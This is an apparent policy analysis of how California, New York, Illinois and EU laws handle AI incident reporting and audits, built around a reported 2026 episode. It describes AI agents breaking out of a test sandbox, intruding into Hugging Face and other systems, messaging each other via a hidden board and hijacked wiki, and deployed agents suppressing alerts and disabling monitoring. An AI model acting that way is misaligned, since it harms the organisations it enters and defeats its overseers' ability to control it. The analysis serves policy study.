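Both deadlines start only when the developer finds out about an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one with good monitoring, and one that never notices the incident has no deadline at all. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office in the state's later lawsuit, alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The EU code partly deals with this problem with the deadlines by asking developers to look for incidents in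 sources such as news reports and research papers. SB 53 has no such provision, although it lets members of the public report incidents to Cal OES.

### The attack under SB 53

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident by four alternative tests. The July attack plainly failed three of them.

| Test | Facts of the attack | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems; nobody has reported an injury | No |
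| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out this behaviour, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents broke out of a sandbox and used an unauthorised message board | Arguable |

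The second and third rows show why the law didn't cover the attack. The agents did the kind of thing lawmakers feared, but they didn't do enough damage. An attack that injured one person through a hospital's computers would have met the third test, but compromising thousands of companies without hurting anyone would have met neither test unless the damage passed $1 billion.

The fourth test doesn't require any injury, so it was the only realistic way to bring the attack under the law. It raises three difficult questions. The first is whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its defences. Exploiting a flaw in a sandbox is more like breaking in than lying, but a hidden message board used by agents that were supposed to be isolated does look like concealment. The second is whether the exception for tests applied. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception,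 which suggests that it did not. The third is whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials could reasonably disagree about that, and OpenAI's description of the event as unprecedented would support the argument that it did.

Pho reported on 9 September that, in the state's view, the attack fell short of the threshold. If so, OpenAI did not have to file a report by 4 August, 15 days after it linked its agents to the attack, and the first annual summary, in 2027, need not include the event.

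A later disclosure fits the fourth test better. According to the Associated Press, the state's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were in actual use rather than under evaluation, and they interfered with the controls that the fourth test mentions. If this doesn't count because the risk of catastrophe was too low, it is hard to think of a realistic event short of a disaster that would.

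Senator Wiener told Pho that the state should have kept to SB 1047, his vetoed first bill. He has a strong case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General when a model acted on its own without a user's request, or when the developer's controls critically failed, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. They would have had to report even if no one had been harmed yet. OpenAI could have disputed whether the July attack raised that risk, but it could not have cited the lack of injuries as a reason not to report.

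### The attack under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. The event must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

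Nobody reported harm to health, and Hugging Face kept running. Serious harm to property and a breach of fundamental rights are more plausible. Many companies depend on the code and data that Hugging Face stores, so a compromise of its systems might count as serious harm to property, though it's unclear from the Act whether this includes damage to data. If the agents read personal information in the database, there may also have been a breach of data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The code of practice is clearer, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and lists cyberattacks as an example. On that reading, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July.

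Commentators disagree about whether the Act applied at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, so Küsters concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in Lawfare, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the rules do cover the July attack but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

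The simplest of the three main replies to the argument for exemption is that one of the two models was already a product. The DIGITAL SME Alliance stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale in Europe and that its developer must report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June and released it in July, so the exact date of its European release matters. The version matters too, because the state's complaint says the attackers ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models and that OpenAI removes safeguards in its experiments. The Commission's 2025 guidelines make it difficult for a company to argue that a version without safeguards is a different model from the one it sells, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its first large training run and count the developer's later work on it as part of the same model.

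The second reply, probably the weakest of the three, is that Article 2(8) doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions, and these agents ended up on somebody else's servers. But the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep this test inside one.

The third argument is that the exemption covers the activity of testing, and an attack on another company is no longer part of the test. A judge might find this attractive, because otherwise a developer that tested carelessly would escape a duty that a careful developer would have after release. But an accident during a test would normally count as part of the testing.

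The attack was probably reportable, mainly because Sol was involved. The case that it was reportable would be much weaker if only the unreleased model had escaped, and a developer's newest and most capable models are always unreleased at first. SB 53 does cover models in internal use, but only when the harm is extreme. An unreleased model that broke into a foreign company and hurt nobody could fall outside both laws.

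OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office before the legal dispute over whether its tests are exempt was settled, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The dispute matters more for follow-up questions, because a developer that believes its tests are exempt has a reason to refuse to answer them.

### Incidents that governments heard about late

In May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software written in the Ruby programming language. The public learned of this on 11 September, when independent security researchers published an account alleging that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

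A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. OpenAI may not have been required to file one. If its account is right, nothing serious happened, and even a failed attack may not have led to any of the harms the Act lists. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Most of the evidence that would settle the dispute is in OpenAI's logs, and a formal report would have had to describe the chain of events.

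News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. He added that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the developer's remedies. Euractiv may have published its article before OpenAI filed the report, in which case OpenAI reported the incident only after the press had asked about it.

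Australia learned in September of a June intrusion into a portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the Californian complaint says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The two reporting laws don't help a government in Australia's position, because covered developers report to offices in Sacramento or Brussels, and neither office has a duty to notify the country whose systems an agent has entered. Australia had to depend on OpenAI to tell it, or on its own security staff to notice.

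Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that AI companies had often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after outsiders had discovered them. But the Hugging Face attack became public within days, probably because the victim was a technology company that caught the intruders itself and announced it. A registry run by volunteers or a small public agency may not notice an attack.

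On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents of this kind, promising to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This threshold is lower than the one in either law, which makes it useful, but OpenAI set it and can change it.

### Brussels asks for more

On 31 July, officials said they might "follow up more formally". Two days later, the AI Office gained its power to demand documents. It sent its first requests for information in August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they followed several high-profile hacking incidents.

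By mid-October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not independently verified the report. But Virkkunen confirmed the subject of the investigation in remarks to the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October. She said the security questions included whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. In November the Commission put further questions to both companies.

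The companies notified the Commission early, as incident reporting is meant to ensure, but the Commission found the documents they sent afterwards too thin. Officials learned from the early notice that something had happened. They needed a power to compel answers to have any hope of finding out why, and lawyers quoted in the coverage were already arguing that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

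### California amends, investigates and sues

Under SB 53, California received no report on the attack, and OpenAI asked the state to amend the law. Governor Newsom made his own proposals in November.

A minimal amendment would remove the words about death or bodily injury from the third test, so that any loss of control of a frontier model counted. That might be too broad, because OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint, and the two staff proposed for Cal OES would have to read a full report on each incident. A narrower rule could require a report within days whenever a model enters somebody else's computer system without permission, and a quarterly list of the remaining incidents. The first requirement would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, Anthropic's three organisations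 and the Australian websites. Whether it covered RubyGems would have depended on the disputed facts.

Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September, without waiting for an amendment, and served a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, and IBTimes UK dates it to October. Both may be right, since the complaint refers to "subpoenas". OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to working with the office and would provide information about the incident and its response.

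On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, as his office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants civil penalties, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order to make OpenAI's testing safe.

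Neither claim is brought under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. The introduction does accuse OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which closely resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to comply with a published safety framework. SB 53 could still play some part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices and so lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

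The state had practical reasons to choose the older law over SB 53. SB 53's ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's framework, whereas the older law covers any misleading statement to customers about safety. The drawback is the penalty for each violation. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted misled customers instead, the total could be far larger. Either way, the order on testing and the surrender of profits probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

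The complaint also gives the fullest public account of information that a government requested and did not receive. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The office says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with some publicly available information, OpenAI's own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. It also told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions."

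These are allegations by one side, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. He objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic's models broke into three organisations and the state has not sued Anthropic. OpenAI also published a technical report and let METR and Redwood look into the attack. But this doesn't answer the complaint about the other incidents, because the published reports dealt mainly with Hugging Face and the Attorney General was asking about more than 80 losses of control.

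IBTimes UK notes that the figure of 80 counts cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may be trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it should not have. Without a list, officials can't tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack, or whether OpenAI had a duty to report any of them to Cal OES or the AI Office. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal records and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which SB 53 does not allow Cal OES to do.

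## Laws that add outside auditors: New York, Illinois and California's 2026 changes

California received no incident report on the Hugging Face attack, and its Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his questions with blog posts and redacted messages. To remedy weak self-reporting, New York is sending the reports to an office with more experience supervising companies, while Illinois and California are turning to outside auditors. Of the three, only Illinois has made an audit compulsory.

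### New York's 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish how they manage safety, as in California. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

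The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has required those firms to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so it has experience with hurried first reports from companies under attack. The new office will assess developers and publish a report every year. Unlike Cal OES, it can also make rules, so it could specify what a filing must contain without new legislation.

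Developers must also register, starting in November 2026 according to WXXI News. Registration lets an office see which of the companies it supervises have filed nothing, though it gives officials no evidence about any model. Cal OES, by contrast, has to work out for itself which companies should be filing.

If New York's RAISE Act had applied to the July attack, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July, three days after the company linked its agents to the intrusion, instead of 4 August. But a shorter deadline doesn't help when an event falls below the reporting threshold, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that New York's law is similar to SB 53. New York's penalties are higher for repeat offenders, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

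### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). State representative Daniel Didech wrote the law, SB 315, and the audits begin in 2028.

Anthropic could choose whether to invite an outside reviewer when METR reviewed its risk reports, but a compulsory audit removes that choice.

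Requiring an audit doesn't by itself give officials the findings, because an auditor normally reports to the company that hired it. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a workable solution. Under the text in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, a developer would have had to hire an auditor every year from 2026, keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was on the market plus five years, and give the Attorney General access on request. The Attorney General could then have compared the developer's public claims with the full report, but would have needed a reason to ask for it.

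Even a yearly audit will often be out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an auditor who began auditing GPT-5.6 at its release could easily have finished after GPT-6 Astra was out.

### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who carry out audits. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The article quoted Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework".

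Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. According to Mondaq's guide to the two laws, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California from 1 January 2029. A covered audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor lists the laws it audits against, its accreditations, its services and its operating procedure. The guide gives two dates for the registry's opening. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought the work forward, sets 1 December 2027.

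AB 1405 bars an auditor from taking a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. An auditor also may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months. This staffing ban covers only work at the audited company, so somebody who ran OpenAI's hacking tests until June could audit Anthropic's in July. A broader ban might leave nobody to do the work because so few experts are available.

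The audit report must state the audit's scope and limits, its results with supporting documents, whether the company kept to its own safety standards, and remedies for any defects. Auditors must keep each report for ten years.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary tier above the registry. An auditor that proves its expertise in assessing AI risk can become an independent verification organisation, or IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency must post the criteria by 1 May 2027 and can suspend or end a designation. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, starting at least a year after its designation, so the first can't arrive before mid-2028. These reports will give legislators very little information about AI models, because they describe the auditors.

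A developer's main reason to buy an audit is probably legal. If somebody sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes the fact that the developer had an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's guide, this could be a mitigating factor. But a company that wants an audit as evidence in court has an incentive to choose an auditor who will give it a favorable report.

The definition of a covered audit also leaves out some of the most useful outside work. METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research probably wouldn't qualify, since SB 53 barely addresses that subject. An unregistered organisation could still carry out such a review, but AB 1405's independence rules would not apply.

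### What the governor's experts recommended

Newsom's order of 18 September also asked the Government Operations Agency to consider four changes to state law:

- placing IVOs on site at large developers for periodic audits;
- independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would test regularly;
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control.

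Some of these had been in SB 1047. Wiener had predicted in February that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), but the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 brought them back himself.

The agency's answer, an 85-page report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman advised on it as outside experts. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model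 designs its own successor without human input.

The announcement gives more prominence to the shutdown power than to the proposals that would change what officials learn. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the proposals most fully, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds who would receive the auditors' findings.

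| Proposal | SB 53 as it stands | What officials would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed auditors test models and give regulators unredacted findings | The developer writes every regular filing | Results and methods from somebody other than the developer |
| The state sets standards for safety, security and transparency | Each developer writes its own framework | Reports that officials can compare |
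| More kinds of incident become reportable, within 48 hours | 15 days, and only for extreme events | Early notice of events like the Hugging Face attack |
| Developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development | Nothing comparable | A regular figure for how much AI is building AI |
| Whistleblower protection extends to contractors and former employees | Certain current employees only | Accounts from outside testers and people who have left |

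The unredacted findings would help governments most. An auditor's full report would include the number of attempts the testers made and the tools they used, if the state's standards required auditors to record these details.

The figure for computing power is the easiest proposal to carry out. Charnock and colleagues had asked for a similar figure, the share of a company's internal computing that goes to its in-house models. Developers would need a common definition of what counts, because the same model may fix a bug in a consumer app one day and rewrite training code the next. The figure also measures only an input. If it doubled in a quarter, officials would know that the company was relying much more on automated research, but not whether the research was going faster.

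That figure would also inform the proposed cap. The report would give the state standby authority to impose one if automated research created a material risk of catastrophe. On its *Newsom* page, the campaign AI Special Session quotes the report's sentence "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately" and objects that the danger may only be clear once it is too late. That objection is much weaker if the state receives frequent, reliable figures in the meantime.

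### A shutdown order needs information first

Under the proposal, officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. According to UA.News, the order would take effect immediately, before any court review, though the developer could ask a judge for an injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that dealt with the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. Cal OES would investigate after every shutdown.

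The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that developers would prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Outside organisations would test the plans and check whether a model could resist being switched off. The newspaper acknowledges that it would be hard to stop a model already running on independent outside servers.

The July attack shows how hard it would be to use the power in time. If a 48-hour deadline had started when OpenAI identified its agents, the state would have heard by 22 July, nine days after the attack ended. The 24-hour limit that Al Bayan reports for imminent catastrophic risks would have the same weakness. On-site auditors with access to live monitoring would have a better chance of warning the state while an order could still help.

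### Where the proposals stand

None of the recommendations was law at the beginning of December 2026. Newsom, who leaves office in January, said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). He thought his successor would otherwise get it done five or six months later (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

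CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), published on 2 December, makes the 30-day target look unlikely. A new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to call a special session, which would let new laws take effect sooner. Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills from the recommendations. He did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and McNerney has proposed one that would set safety standards and make evaluations mandatory. Newsom planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed.

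Becerra has promised "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He also called Newsom's report a starting point, so the details could change.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's assessors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, like the 2023 commitments to publish and share information, but it provides for outside checks.

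OpenAI has given the first detailed account of how such a promise might work in practice. On 16 November, the day California sued it, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors of its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the accord. Depending on the project, assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.

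This is more access than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's reports, mainly from documents and written answers, but less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had offered in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who wanted to report that a test had been run badly.

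OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The point about standards is fair, but it is also a reason for a public body to write them, since OpenAI currently decides the scope, the access and the list of approved staff.

### The federal effort to displace state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order seeking a single national policy on AI. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard could directly affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for power to pre-empt state AI regulation, according to the compliance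 site Tech Jacks Solutions.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The state laws remain in force unless Congress or a valid federal regulation based on an existing statute overrides them, or a court strikes them down. Even so, developers have a reason to delay spending on compliance, and states have reason to expect lawsuits.

Supporters of a national rule argue that three states with different deadlines, definitions and offices create paperwork without adding safety. They have a point, since a developer may soon owe reports to Sacramento, New York and Brussels after an incident, each on a different deadline. Wiener responds, according to Broadband Breakfast, that it is absurd for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing as well. He would accept SB 53 as the national standard. The case for displacing state laws would be much stronger if the federal replacement required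 at least as much information, which the accord does not because nobody can enforce it.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. METR doesn't sell accounting services to Anthropic or OpenAI, so the pressure he described is more about access than money, and rules about financial interests would not remove it.

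The experts' report suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. There is good evidence for this from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings measured again. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

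The repeat measurements were probably important, but they are harder to arrange for AI than for smoke because a second team would need the same model version and tools. The state could still afford to repeat a few tests a year without telling auditors which ones.

The report suggests adding a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spending the proceeds on CalCompute, a public computing service. This seems mistaken, because it gives companies a reason to buy smaller audits. A levy on developers' revenue could avoid this problem and pay for the auditors themselves.

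### Audited against what

An auditor who checks SB 53 compliance has to use the developer's own framework, however vague it is, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules the company didn't write. Newsom's 2024 worry about a false sense of security applies at least as well to a certificate of SB 53 compliance based on the developer's own framework.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone knows enough to write state standards for the risk of losing human control of AI. She thinks outside verification is valuable but premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its overseers. A model may do well on behavioural tests only because training taught it to pass them.

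She is right about loss of control, and the problem is worse because Astra's reasoning has become harder to read. Her objection is weaker for hacking, where test results are clear because the model either broke in or didn't. The state could also begin setting a standard before defining a safe level of risk, by requiring every developer to record the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and all the results, including those it chose not to publish. Auditors can check such a record today, and it would add to the public evidence for a later safety standard.

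### Whether there are enough auditors

Skilled testers are scarce, but relatively few are needed. If ten developers each released four frontier models a year, and each release needed eight people for the EU code's 20 working days, testing would take 6,400 working days a year, or about 29 people working full time. If auditors stayed on site all year, as Newsom's order contemplated, a team of eight at each developer would require 80 people.

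California could probably find 80 people by 2029 if it could pay them. Finding the right mix of skills would be harder, since someone who can judge a browser exploit usually can't judge a virology protocol. METR declined to assess part of Anthropic's argument for that reason. Developers also tend to release models around the same time, and they compete for the same specialists. SB 813 should save some time by letting auditors reuse work done for similar requirements elsewhere. For example, an audit for Illinois might count in California after a check for gaps.

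### Procedures and capabilities

An audit can confirm that a company followed its procedures without showing a government what the model can do. An auditor could certify that OpenAI had scored Astra's virology test correctly, but the government would still have only a written test result. AB 1405 defines covered audits by internal controls, so they have the same limit.

Checks on procedures are still worth having because some of the worst failures in 2026 were procedural, including the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. An auditor who pulled a single contractor chat and asked for its filter log would have found that gap. But if the auditor had sampled from all traffic, and contractor chats made up one in a thousand, it would have taken about 3,000 random chats for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one (1 − 0.999^3000). The auditor therefore has to know the system well enough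 to sample each kind of traffic separately.

Somebody independent has to run a model to learn about its capabilities. Under the November recommendations, auditors would test models throughout training, development and deployment, with sufficient access to do so. The British institute's tests of Astra qualified OpenAI's own account of the model's behaviour, but the institute needed OpenAI's consent to run them. Under the recommendations, a developer that wanted to keep training frontier models could not refuse the auditors' tests.
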